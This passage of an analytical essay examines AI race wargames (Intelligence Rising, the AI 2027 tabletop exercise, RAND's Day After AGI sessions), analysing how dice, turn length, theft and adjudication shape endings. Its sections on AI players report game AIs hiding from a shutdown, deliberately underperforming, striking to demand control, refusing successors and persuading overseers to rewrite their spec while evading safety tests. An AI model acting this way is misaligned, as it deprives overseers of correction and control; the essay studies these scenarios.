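The same two years can be divided into eight quarters, with each team's chance of finishing at some point in the two years kept at 19/27. The chance per quarter, q, then has to satisfy 1 − (1 − q)⁸ = 19/27, which makes it about 14 per cent. Putting q in place of p in the formula gives ties in about 8 per cent of first finishes. Most of the ties in the two-year version were races that one team would have won by at least a quarter if the game had recorded the quarter in which each team finished.

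Ties are even more common with more teams. With two-year turns, a race between three equal teams would end in a tie for first 81 per cent of the time, and a race between four would do so 93 per cent of the time. With quarterly turns, the figures are 15 and 22 per cent.

Long turns can therefore produce a multipolar ending even when one actor leads by months. Whether that ending is realistic depends on how quickly the leader could use its advantage. If a state with RTAI could disable its rivals' weapons and data centres within weeks, the game should have ended unipolar, and the two-year turn prevented that. If the state would need several years to turn its technology into power over other countries, its rivals would have caught up anyway, and the multipolar ending is reasonable.

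The designers use long turns to save time. A round takes about half an hour, so four two-year turns fit into an afternoon, while playing the same eight years in quarters would take 16 hours. Axios reports that an abbreviated version of the game takes about three hours, but Gruetzemacher said that attempts to shorten it further had failed. An option that would take less time than quarterly turns is to keep the two-year turns and, whenever two teams finish together, roll again to see who was ahead and by how many months. The players could then decide how the leader uses those months.

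### Why ties are more dangerous

Each system gets its own safety roll, so a shared finish is riskier than a lone one. If each system had a 2/3 chance of being safe, to use an illustrative figure again, both systems in a two-team tie would be safe only 4/9 of the time (2/3 × 2/3).

The table combines this roll with the two-team race. The percentages are rounded.

| Result of the first finish | Two-year turns | Quarterly turns |
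|---|---|---|
| One team finishes alone and its system is safe | 30% | 62% |
| Both teams finish and both systems are safe | 24% | 3% |
| At least one system is unsafe | 45% | 35% |

Changing only the turn length doubles the share of races with a single safe winner, the result closest to a unipolar ending, and cuts the share of bad outcomes by about ten percentage points. In the two-year column alone, races to RTAI look very dangerous and unlikely to produce one winner, in large part because of the turn length.

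The 4/9 chance that a tie is safe assumes that the two systems fail for unrelated reasons. Two real companies might rely on the same published safety methods and share their flaws. In the extreme case, where both systems are safe or neither is, a tie would be safe two times in three, the same as a lone finish. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think that coordination on safety research is critical, and in their game it can improve every team's odds. But as long as the teams roll separately, each additional finisher makes a disaster more likely.

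### What each side starts with

The two blocs don't start out perfectly matched. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention that the American companies have a talent advantage that China has to overcome. In the version Avin and colleagues describe, talent directly affects a project's chance of success, because a team rolls one die for each unit of talent it assigns to the project.

The table shows what an uneven start would do. It divides six dice between a leader and a rival in different ways, with turns still lasting two years and one success needed to finish.

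| Leader's dice and rival's dice | Leader finishes alone | Tie | Rival finishes alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 23% | 54% | 23% |
| 4 and 2 | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| 5 and 1 | 63% | 32% | 5% |

A leader with five times the rival's talent still fails to finish alone in more than a third of races. One success is enough, so each additional die adds less than the one before, and the long turn gives the weaker team time to get lucky. Even so, moving two dice from one side to the other nearly triples the leader's chance of a lone finish. A designer who thinks the United States is far ahead and one who thinks the race is close could run the same game, with equally sensible players, and report very different frequencies of dominance. (The AI 2027 team's game has a starting point of its own, and uses dice for the AIs' values as well.)

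Some differences between the two blocs come from the rules rather than the starting numbers. Only the United States has elections, which the facilitator settles with a roll that takes account of factors such as unemployment and foreign interference. When an American player tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator requires extra checks, such as a roll for opposition in Congress or a legal challenge by the company. If nationalisation took one three-dice roll in China and two in the United States, it would succeed 70 per cent of the time in China and 50 per cent in the United States.

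The designers built China's steadiness and its easier control over its companies into the games, so these traits can hardly count as evidence about the real countries. Such differences can greatly affect whether one actor becomes dominant. In one example from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, China nationalises Baidu and gains enough cyber power to have a decisive advantage.

The designers also built the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early on regulation or foresight, and then observed that companies outpaced governments in most games. The players had some influence on this, because a government team could have acted early, but the default favored companies.

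### Few teams

Gruetzemacher and colleagues defend using only four teams to represent a race that affects the whole world. They argue that a few companies, and the states that govern them, hold far more power over AI than anyone else, largely because of the cost of computing. They think a larger wargame with many more actors would be worthwhile, though the extra actors might make little difference.

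The number of teams affects the endings in two opposite ways. Adding racers makes a tie for first place more likely, as in the calculation above. Leaving out all other actors makes domination easier, because the winner has to impose its will on only three others. India, the EU and a dozen smaller nuclear or industrial powers might together resist a winner that no single rival could. According to Axios, the organisers add Google or another technology company when they have more players, so the number of racers can depend on turnout.

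Because the game has a small set of actors, it would almost never end with a startup overtaking the giants and dominating them, though that is a possible future. Startups appear only as shocks that the facilitator introduces, never as teams with their own plans. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list this as a limitation, since small startups were leading the development of the most innovative AI when they wrote.

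### Theft and the last turn

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) or secret algorithms was one of the most common events across all their games. Teams often discovered late in the game that a rival had taken years of their work.

The rules on theft can matter more than the length of a turn. In the two-team race with two-year turns, one team finishes alone 46 per cent of the time. That falls to 14 per cent if the loser gets one attempt to steal the finished system before play stops, with the usual 70 per cent chance for three dice, and can use it at once. With quarterly turns and the same chance of theft, lone finishes fall from 92 to 27 per cent.

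In reality, a thief also needs enough chips to run what it has stolen. The game originally combined researchers, data and computing power in a single number, but the designers later added a separate mechanism for computing power at a participant's request. A thief short of chips might gain much less under this mechanism, so theft should produce fewer ties in games where it limits who can run RTAI.

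Theft is especially effective on the last turn because the victim has no time to respond. Players know roughly when that turn will come, because the briefing gives them the number of rounds. A team that has kept a promise for fear of retaliation loses that reason on the last turn, and if its partners expect it to cheat then, they may decide to cheat a turn earlier. Any team that wants RTAI also has to try for it before the game ends, so finishes bunch together at the end and ties become more common than in the calculation, which treats the teams as independent.

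A treaty holds only if every party keeps it through the same turn. If four parties each had an independent 80 per cent chance of keeping their word, all four would do so only 41 per cent of the time. Verification can raise each party's chance, but one defector is still enough to start a race.

A designer could keep players from knowing which round is last by rolling a die after each round and stopping on a 6. The game would last six rounds on average, and nobody could safely plan to cheat at the end. But some sessions would finish after half an hour and others would last many hours.

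### The facilitator's picture of the world

Much of what happens in Intelligence Rising depends on the facilitator's beliefs about AI and politics rather than on the rules. Avin and colleagues tried to correct for this by keeping up with research and inviting players to challenge rulings in the debrief. The debrief can improve the next game, but it can't change the ending of the one just played.

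New facilitators don't necessarily bring a different view, because the existing ones recruit them through their own professional networks.

In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) measured how much rulings change with the adjudicator and with how much freedom the adjudicator has. The study used an exercise about a July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Like Intelligence Rising, the exercise combines judgement with dice, though it is not an AI race game. A player states the odds that an action will work, the adjudicator turns them into a target number, and the roll of a 20-sided die determines whether it works. Epstein had AI models rule again on 378 scripted actions from nine games, with every die roll kept fixed.

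Epstein compared four procedures for deciding whether a player's action succeeds. In rigid adjudication, a formula sets the target for the die roll. A semi-rigid judge may adjust the formula's result within limits, while a free judge sets the target without the formula. The fourth procedure takes the median ruling of four AI models, each judging freely. In one case, a player claimed a 60 per cent chance of success and the die showed 10. The formula set a target of 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, judging freely, set the target at 12 and added nothing, so the action failed on the same roll.

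Rulings depended more on how much freedom the judge had than on whether the judge was Anthropic's Opus 5 or Gemini. When a model ruled on the same actions a second time, 3 to 6 per cent of outcomes changed under semi-rigid adjudication and 14 to 16 per cent under free adjudication. Replacing Opus 5 with Gemini changed only about 3 percentage points more of the outcomes than a repeat run did, and nine games are too few to be sure of that difference.

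The panel reversed 40 of the formula's 378 outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. Because these changes mostly offset each other, the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279, and checking the total for bias would have revealed almost nothing.

This kind of cancelling protects a result only if the result depends on many rulings. One event, the adoption of a condition on releasing future AI agents, depended on 190 rulings. It occurred in all nine games in every adjudicator's first run, and in eight of nine in one repeat. Another event, in which a new generation of agents takes up its predecessors' work, depended on 15 rulings. It occurred in six of the nine games under the formula and in all nine under the panel. For every judge that Epstein ran a second time, the number of games with this event changed between runs.

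The endings of Intelligence Rising probably behave more like the event that depended on 15 rulings. The outcome of an afternoon's play can depend on whether a theft succeeds on the last turn, or on how likely the facilitator thinks it is that an AI system is safe. If dominance depended on one such ruling per game, changing the adjudicator could raise its frequency from two games in three to every game, as it did for Epstein's agents, even if every player acted the same way.

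Epstein used no human judges, so the percentages can't be applied to Avin, Fox or Gruetzemacher. A human facilitator who has watched the whole game might be more consistent than a model that is given one action and its own earlier rulings, or might be swayed by a persuasive player. The scripted players couldn't react to a changed ruling. In a live game, a failed theft in the second turn changes what everyone does in the third, so the effect on the ending could be larger. Because the exercise has no correct answers, the results show how much rulings vary but not which were right. Epstein tested only one scenario and is affiliated with the Long Game Project, which made the exercise.

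Epstein recommends that anyone publishing a conclusion also report how many rulings it depends on. After each run of an AI race game, a facilitator could note which rulings would have changed the kind of ending if reversed. A unipolar ending that would have stayed unipolar if any single ruling were reversed is much better evidence about the players than one that depended on the last roll.

### How far the designers' defence holds

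Avin and colleagues say they deliberately sped up AI progress in their game, partly because role-play is best suited to large and uncertain changes, and partly to make the game more dramatic. They also argue that if transformative AI could arrive within decades, decision-makers need to practise for it now. They say they tell players in every debrief that the game is biased towards fast progress. Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that a fast pace keeps the politics recognisable, since nobody knows who will govern China in 2060.

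The game's designers set the pace faster than their own median estimates and later found, to their chagrin, that it was surprisingly close to what happened. This supports their judgement about the pace, but progress through 2024 could not show whether rivals would reach RTAI in the same two years or how likely a finished system was to be safe. The endings depend on both. They also depend on the pace, because in a slower game more runs would stop before anyone had RTAI, and most of those would count as multipolar only because the race was unfinished.

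The designers' other defence is that players can escape the rules, which is largely true. Avin and colleagues saw players work "around" the research system by proposing new products and founding new organisations, and teams in later games merged or created joint bodies that the designers had not set up, so a free action can change even the number of actors. A player who thinks the game is too pessimistic about treaties can propose inspectors, chip controls or a shared laboratory, and a good facilitator will take the idea seriously.

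But an escape uses one of a team's two actions and has to go through the same facilitator, who decides how well the inspectors work. Free actions also have little effect on the final minutes, because the safety roll typically still happens even when a treaty has held. Players have the most freedom in the middle of the game and the least in the part that determines whether anyone ends up dominant.

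## Games in which the AI is a player

In Intelligence Rising, dice and the facilitator decide what the AI does. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that wrote AI 2027, has a participant play the AI in its game. That person can bargain, stall and scheme on the AI's behalf throughout the game, and the AI can finish as the most powerful actor in the world.

### How the exercise works

The exercise takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page. Past players include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists. One player, commenting on the forum post *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, remembered a session lasting more than six hours.

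Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, took part in a session with a dozen players. Other participants played the US president and the president's chief of staff, and one man played the entire AI safety community. Other sessions have had players for China, Europe and the leading AI companies. Each 30-minute round represents a few months, so a six-month lead is less likely to look like a tie than in Intelligence Rising, where each turn represents two years.

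The game starts in April 2027, partway through the AI 2027 story. An American company has just built a superhuman coder, an AI that programs better than the best human engineers. China has stolen the model's weights and is running its own copy. AI is speeding up research on both sides.

Adler played the AI and began by rolling dice for its values, because the organisers believe that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended. The roll produced an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity. In another session, the player drew the AI's goals at random from a range that included aligned goals (those its developers intended), misaligned goals and mixtures of the two.

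The safety roll comes first here, rather than last as in Intelligence Rising, so the other players have hours to find out what kind of AI they face. They may catch a misaligned AI or make a deal with it, which gives them more say in whether it takes over.

However, Adler noted that he was not a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human), so his plans were probably all worse than a real one's would be. The facilitator can compensate by ruling that a mediocre plan succeeds, but that gives the facilitator more say over the ending. The player who remembered six hours wanted faithful responses to people's creative strategies but felt that the game master only had time for "quick ad-hoc calls".

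### More than 30 runs and no tally

The AI Futures Project has developed and run more than 30 iterations of the exercise. The project's *AI 2027* puts the number of exercises that informed the scenario at approximately 25, and its credits mention "more than a dozen". These numbers are compatible if the smaller ones are earlier or looser counts. The project also lets other people run the exercise, and it doesn't specify whether the total includes their games.

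It does not appear to have published a tally of endings. According to its summary, most runs end with the development of superintelligence. The AI sometimes follows human intentions and is sometimes misaligned. There are always cyberattacks, Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few runs escalate to a third world war.

None of this shows how often any of the five kinds of ending occurred. A run that ends with superintelligence could be unipolar, multipolar or an AI takeover, depending on who controls the system and whether rivals have one too. If "a few" means three or four of the 30 runs, world war broke out in 10 to 13 per cent, but some of those wars may have ended before the game did.

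The project comes closest to describing a dominant human actor when it notes that governments are sometimes "asleep at the wheel" and cede power to the leading company. By contrast, players of Intelligence Rising often objected to the idea of a company capturing the future. The games' different starting points may explain some of the difference. A company that already has a superhuman coder and is perhaps three rounds from superintelligence doesn't first have to become rich enough to rival a state.

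The games and the AI 2027 scenario are not independent evidence. Early games informed the scenario, which now supplies the opening position and pace of later games. Many players have presumably read it and know its two endings. The organisers also have firm expectations. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, Thomas Larsen and colleagues recall predicting that a race would lead to extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. A member of the AI Futures Project facilitated Adler's session.

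### A cautious America and a cautious China

Players' accounts are the main public record of how individual runs ended. They are not a representative sample, because people tend to write up the games that surprised them.

One player took part in two runs that differed mainly in which government was cautious. In the first, the American government was far more worried about AI, and more competent, than the organisers expect the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. This counts as an agreed ending if the pause still held when play stopped.

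The AIs easily won the second run, in which China was the cautious and competent power. China's player had to treat both an AI catastrophe and American dominance of AI as unacceptable, while everyone else behaved as the group would expect in reality.

The player explained the results in terms of bargaining power. If talks fail, the United States can go back to a race it will probably win, at some risk of an AI takeover. China's alternative is much worse, so in the first run it was happy to accept almost any American proposal that gave it a share of the future. China could not get economic partners such as Brazil to support a counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States. When China makes the proposal, as in the second run, an American government that doesn't care about takeover risk has little reason to listen.

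Some invented numbers illustrate the asymmetry. Suppose that the United States would win a race 80 per cent of the time and China 20 per cent, that a quarter of races end in an AI takeover regardless of who is ahead, and that each side cares only about its expected share of the future. If they race, the United States can expect 60 per cent of the future (0.8 × 0.75) and China 15 per cent (0.2 × 0.75), so both would do better under a safe deal that gives the United States 70 per cent and China 30 per cent.

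If the American player ignores the takeover risk, racing seems to be worth 80 per cent, so the United States turns that deal down. China could still gain by offering 82 per cent and keeping 18, but its instructions in the second run ruled out American dominance. China's role may therefore have ruled out the only deals that such an American player would accept.

Kokotajlo, the project's director, thought that China could have played more aggressively, which is a reason not to read much into a single run. The results could also be due to chance, since two runs would produce this exact pattern a quarter of the time even if the AIs won half of all games regardless of which government was cautious. The AI's goals may also have differed between the runs.

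The second run included an unusual attack on the leaders' advantage. Non-nuclear missiles destroyed data centres and with them much of the world's computing power. This made Taiwan, the largest source of new chips, more important. If its factories add 4 per cent to the world's stock in a month, and strikes destroy three-quarters of that stock, the same month's output equals 16 per cent of what remains. Such an attack can erase the existing lead and allow whoever controls the factories to gain a new one.

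### A shutdown that came too late

Another run based on AI 2027 took place in Washington with well-known AI thinkers and former government officials. The AI went rogue so obviously that the players agreed to shut AI down internationally and unplug all the servers. According to *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a post by one of the players, they still lost because the shutdown took a few months of game time, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers around the world.

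The run is hard to classify because play stopped before the AI had won. At the end, the players largely agreed that the AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone and find a way to expand its power, but human governments were still in charge and an international shutdown was in force. A coder who follows the players' verdict would record an AI takeover, while one who goes by the state of the world when play stopped would probably record an agreed ending.

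The verdict also depended on what a superintelligence could do with very little hardware. The group had no way to test this in the game, so its members relied on what they already believed.

### AIs that refused to build their successors

In one of the project's exercises, all the AIs were misaligned, and they declined to improve themselves into superintelligences because they didn't think they could control the result. Like its makers, a misaligned AI risks creating a more powerful successor that doesn't share its goals.

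Forum users disagreed about whether real AIs would behave this way. One argued that AIs would face the pressures that keep humans racing, because an AI that refuses may expect a rival company's AI to go ahead anyway, and training may favour AIs that believe their alignment methods work. Another replied that people race partly because they are unsure the danger is real, and that smarter AIs would be less unsure and coordinate better. A third thought the refusal made sense only if alignment was close to impossible, because otherwise a machine slightly smarter than people might solve it.

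Well-meaning AIs have also refused to cooperate. In one run, the Western AI was aligned, but the other players did not know this. Whenever they tried to find out what it could do, it announced that it was deliberately underperforming, which horrified them. Its player said afterwards that the aim was a smooth transition to a world with AGI.

In a third run, the American AI stopped working on new capabilities after the US administration took over its company, and demanded that people it trusted be put in charge. It was still willing to sabotage China's progress. The person who described this run considered it unrealistic because the AI had started with an optimistic mix of values.

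The accounts of these three games don't report how the games ended, but they show that an AI can delay the race for reasons of its own. The delay gives rivals time to catch up and makes an early unipolar ending less likely. Games that decide AI safety with a single roll exclude this possibility.

### Who has won when an AI wins

Of the six runs described above, one ended in an AI takeover, and the players judged that a second did too. None of the six accounts mentions a dominant state or company, so these runs include an ending with one dominant actor only if an AI counts as an actor.

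An AI that is loyal to someone is harder to code, because the coder has to work out whose will it carries out.

| The dominant system | Who can impose their will | Ending |
|---|---|---|
| One AI that obeys a company's leaders | Those leaders | Unipolar |
| One AI that obeys whoever writes its instructions | Whoever controls the computers | Unipolar, though the winner may be a faction within the company |
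| One AI with good values that chooses which humans may govern | The AI | AI takeover |
| One AI with goals of its own | The AI | AI takeover |
| Several AIs with separate goals that can resist each other | No single AI | AI takeover, multipolar among the AIs |

The second row comes from the cautious-China run. The AIs' goals included following their "spec", a developer's document on how its models should behave, and the group used OpenAI's real one as a reference. As the player read it, the AIs had to put principles such as human rights first and the system prompt, an operator's standing instructions, second. During a power struggle inside an American lab, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write that prompt. Larsen and colleagues likewise warn that aligned AI could leave a tiny group, or even one person, in control of the world's only superintelligences for some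 months. A coder who treats each company as one actor would miss a power struggle inside it.

The third row would have applied to the American AI that went on strike if it had got its way. People would still have held every office, but only with the AI's approval.

The share of games that end in AI takeover also depends on the odds the designer sets for the AI being misaligned. Suppose a misaligned AI takes over in 80 per cent of games and an aligned one in 10 per cent. If the AI is misaligned in a quarter of games, takeovers make up 27.5 per cent of the total (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1). If it is misaligned in three-quarters, they make up 62.5 per cent, even with equally skilful and careful players. Reporting results separately for aligned and misaligned AIs would avoid this problem and show how often people contain a misaligned AI.

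### How many AIs there should be

The player's account of the cautious-China run started an argument about the number of AI factions in the game. One reader expected the real world to contain thousands or millions of equally intelligent AIs with separate goals. In this reader's view, an AI's goals come mostly from its system prompt and the software around it, while the developer's spec only sets limits. Copies of one model with different instructions would therefore be different actors, and a game with only one to four AI actors would leave out most of them.

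A participant who defended the game replied that computing power is very unevenly distributed. The AIs in OpenAI's data centres had essentially the same system prompt and worked towards the company's goals. They made up 20 per cent of the world's AI population at the start of the game and a little over half at one point. The top five factions controlled around 90 per cent of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. Everyone else's AIs could cause trouble and give warnings but had no significant power.

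Kokotajlo gave a similar argument on the 80,000 Hours podcast. If one to five companies each run a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, he said, about ten minds get to decide almost everything. (Multiplying his ranges gives anything from 1 to 15.)

These figures support modelling a handful of factions, but they don't amount to a unipolar world. If the largest faction has 20 per cent of the computing power and the next four share 70 per cent, any coalition of the others can outweigh the leader. If power is proportional to computing power, a leader with just over 50 per cent is stronger than all the others together. The leader in the cautious-China game passed 50 per cent during play, so the count could depend on when the facilitator stopped the game.

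It is also debatable whether power is proportional to computing power. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* discusses alignment researcher Paul Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption", which says that if alignment is solved, aligned AIs can fight for control as effectively as rogue ones, so the outcome depends on which side has more resources. The post argues that this probably would not hold if people allowed their own AIs to do only simple, predictable tasks while a rogue AI acted at superhuman speed.

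Small factions probably matter most when the large ones pause. In one phase of the cautious-China game, the general public had access to frontier AIs but didn't change the outcome much, though a participant thought they could have if there had been a pause. In the Washington run, the players had switched off every AI that might have competed with the fugitive, so it had no rival even though it ran on only a few computers. A game with only a handful of factions may therefore model a race fairly well but make a pause look safer than it would be.

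### Starting nine months before superintelligence

The game begins in April 2027, and in the AI 2027 story superintelligence arrives about nine months later, around the end of the year. The organisers chose April because it is the last point in their scenario that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". They doubt that any company's security will soon be good enough to keep China out, and they consider major government intervention unlikely before a company has automated its research engineers. Once that automation happens, they expect governments to consider extreme moves, and they want people to practise those decisions.

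This is a good reason to begin there, but a late start makes some endings harder to reach. If each round covers three months, the players have three rounds before superintelligence is due. A worried government might use the first to persuade its own side and the second to negotiate, leaving one to set up inspections. In the cautious-China run, China spent everything it had on closing the gap in computing power and was still in a difficult position. A country with no advanced AI in April 2027 has almost no chance of becoming a serious competitor.

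However, the starting position doesn't particularly favour the United States, because China already has a copy of the leading model. It narrows the race to two countries and a few companies. All of them depend on AIs whose values they don't know, so the AI is the most likely to benefit.

A game that starts late and lasts one afternoon is also a weak test of treaties. In *AI 2040*, the United States and China make their deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, while dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. A game with eight half-hour rounds, each representing three months, covers only two years. Unless the facilitator skips ahead, a pause that lasts until the end of the game has held for less than a fifth of the time the plan requires.

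### Persuasive AIs

The player who described the cautious-China run concluded that an AI could effectively take over the world by persuasion quite early, before it was superhuman at persuading people. Once AIs are capable enough, every important leader needs AI advisers to keep up with the others. The AIs can then use any conflict between humans to advance their own goals.

Persuasion can also make an obedient AI dangerous. A misaligned AI that follows its spec and accepts correction may gradually persuade the people who maintain the spec to rewrite it to reflect the AI's values. The AI can then pursue those values without breaking a rule. The AI in this game sought power within ethical limits. The American labs' safety tests missed the problem because they mainly checked for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided.

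The same player was not sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the exercises, but thought developers should be cautious in case they were. The AI Futures Project gave persuasion and manipulation a larger role in its written scenario about several AIs competing for control than it did in AI 2027.

A game is more likely to end with one dominant actor if an AI player is very persuasive, because it can advise many governments and companies at once and gain influence over all of them without a war. This effect would be weaker if rival leaders relied on rival AIs, since each AI could warn its client about the others.

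Persuasion is also one of the hardest abilities to role-play. The person playing the AI is only as persuasive as a person, and the other players know that the AI may be misaligned. For the AI to be more persuasive, the facilitator has to rule that the president is convinced, or the president's player has to pretend to be. Either way, the game can't show whether a wary president would have said no.

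## Exercises run by RAND, governments and other groups

Some players in RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises have held the government jobs they play, so the exercises are a good source on how a president's advisers might react to a race. They can't show who would win, because each session ends with the players' advice to the president.

RAND first used the "Day After" format to study nuclear proliferation and applied it to cyber conflict in the 1990s. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes an exercise about an imagined crisis between Iran and the United States, which the organisers ran six times, revising it as they went. The AGI sessions take two hours, need no preparation and have 10 to 16 participants, as Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues explain in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (2025). An expert briefs the group on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in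 the future, and the group discusses what the president should do. A second briefing then moves the crisis forward, usually making it worse.

RAND writes the scenario in advance, so the participants' recommendations don't change who is ahead. A group that wanted to shut down every data centre hears much the same news in the second briefing as a group that wanted to wait.

By October 2025, RAND had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, according to Rich Girven, a member of the team. He counted more than 1,400 player hours, with 13 to 14 people per session.

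### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six sessions about a race between the United States and China. At the usual group size, these would have involved 60 to 96 people. In the first turn, US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company asks for direct government support because it has passed a performance threshold that it says amounts to AGI.

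If the company is right, the United States is now ahead, regardless of what the group advised in the first turn. Participants had to judge whether to believe the company and whether China's timetable was realistic.

They also debated what was holding the American companies back. Many wanted the government to invest capital and relax energy regulations, and other ideas included giving the labs access to sensitive or even classified data. The United States could also try to slow the Chinese programme, or give up some of its lead in exchange for an entente with China, an understanding between rivals that falls short of an alliance.

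The choice depended largely on whether participants thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who thought so favoured more aggressive action, taken too quickly for the government's normal procedures. They also gave more serious thought to options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China harder to control. Participants who worried more about AI's danger to humanity than about falling behind China were more willing to seek an entente.

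A belief that one actor will end up dominant can make a race more likely, even if the belief is wrong. Participants in Two Moonshots wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether the advantage would last, which suggests that many of them were unsure. Two Moonshots provides only the group's opinion as evidence on this question. An AI race game could test the belief by letting the leader try to use its advantage while a Chinese team responded.

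### Robot Insurgency

The four Robot Insurgency sessions took place over two months starting in spring 2025 and had 50 participants. Seven were current or former senior US officials ("principals"), ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in the fourth session had worked in government, while the third had one government staff member and 11 analysts, nine of them junior.

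In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the group learns that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents, whose motives are unknown, are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have started taking control of factories.

In the first turn, participants' advice depended on who they suspected. If China was behind the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were behind it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. A rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. Participants thought it would be very hard to mobilise against China while working closely with it, so they wanted a way to identify the attacker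 quickly. They also looked for measures that would help in all three cases, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

After the second briefing, participants in all four sessions wanted to attack the rogue agents. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics. Participants in all four also said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital, and that the two governments should set up a back channel before any such crisis.

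The session ends with the agents still spreading. They might go on to take over, or the counterattack might work, perhaps with the loss of much of the world's electronics. Anyone classifying the ending would have to make up what happens next.

### What RAND could count

RAND could count the recommendations by recording, for each session, whether the group advised the president to speed up American AI, negotiate with China, sabotage China's programme or form a partnership with the companies. Each option would need its own yes or no, because a group might recommend both funding an American lab and opening talks with Beijing.

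Smith and colleagues come close to this, but they count the sessions in which a point arose, whether or not the group adopted it. They often specify whether that was one session, two or all four, which is more precise than the "often" that Predd and colleagues use for Two Moonshots. In all four sessions, for example, "at least some participants" argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against AI-enabled cyberattacks, but that might mean only one person in a group of 12.

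Even if all four groups did formally recommend working with China, the result would not be conclusive, because if only half of all such groups would make that recommendation, four in a row would still do so about 6 per cent of the time. The scenario also makes China a natural partner by giving both countries the same enemy, whereas Two Moonshots presents China as a rival.

A rate pooled across scenarios would therefore depend on how many sessions RAND ran of each one. If 90 per cent of Robot Insurgency groups and 30 per cent of Two Moonshots groups recommended talks (both figures are invented), then four sessions of Robot Insurgency and six of Two Moonshots would give an expected rate of 54 per cent. Swapping the numbers of sessions would raise it to 66 per cent, even with the same rate within each scenario.

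Even sessions with the same scenario differ. RAND made small changes to the Robot Insurgency scenario and the courses of action it offered as it learned from earlier sessions. It may also give future groups better-developed options. A group that receives a detailed plan for a back channel to Beijing is probably more likely to recommend one than a group that has to come up with the idea itself.

RAND could do a proper count because a dedicated notetaker records every session. Smith and colleagues say RAND will look for trends once it has enough runs of a single scenario. As of October 2025, it had run 52 sessions across nine scenarios, an average of about six each. If RAND reached 100 sessions of one scenario and half the groups chose to negotiate, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points. That would be a useful estimate of what American advisers recommend in that scenario,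 but not of who ends up dominant.

### Mutual sabotage as a calculation

RAND has also studied the race without human players. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as facing a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other even though both would gain from cooperating. Cooperation produces the most economic growth in the model, but if the two countries choose only once, the equilibrium is mutual sabotage, meaning that neither can do better by changing only its own choice. Another RAND report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, is named after the same dilemma.

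The numbers below are invented to illustrate how this works. The first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese one.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **US cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US sabotages** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets 4 from sabotage and 3 from cooperation. If China sabotages, the United States gets 2 from sabotage and 1 from cooperation. Sabotage is better for the United States in both cases, and the same is true for China, so both sabotage and get 2, when they could have had 3 by both cooperating. Game theorists call sabotage a "dominant" strategy here because it is best whatever the other side does. This use of the word is unrelated to one country dominating the other, which doesn't happen in this example.

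Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough in AGI might produce. Each addition makes the rivalry more intense and less stable. This is somewhat surprising for repeated play, which usually makes cooperation easier by giving each side something to lose. In the example above, suppose that one act of sabotage ends cooperation for good, and that each side values a payoff in the next round at a fraction d of the same payoff now. Cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − d), while sabotaging now is worth 4 + 2d/(1 − d). Cooperating is worth at least as much as sabotaging if d is at least one half.

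Wonder weapons could undo this cooperation. If each round carries a chance h that a breakthrough makes past cooperation irrelevant, the weight on the next round falls from d to d(1 − h). With d at 0.9, cooperation fails once h exceeds about 44 per cent. A breakthrough could also spoil a repeated game in other ways, and Root's model may work differently.

Finally, Root adds risks that both countries share, such as misuse or loss of control of AI, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation. In the example, suppose each act of sabotage costs both countries an amount c because it makes an AI disaster more likely. Sabotaging a cooperative rival now yields 4 − c, compared with 3 for cooperating. Against a rival that sabotages, sabotage yields 2 − 2c, compared with 1 − c for cooperating. If c is above 1, cooperation is better in both cases, so both countries should cooperate.

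The people in Two Moonshots were in effect arguing about the size of c, the shared harm from racing. Those who feared AI itself thought the harm was large, and those who feared China thought it was small compared with the danger of coming second. Root's model shows what follows from each belief, but not how many officials hold each one, and solving the model again always gives the same result. Mutual sabotage in the one-shot model therefore shouldn't be counted as another game ending, or as a rate of 100 per cent.

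### A Canadian workshop that began with the winner

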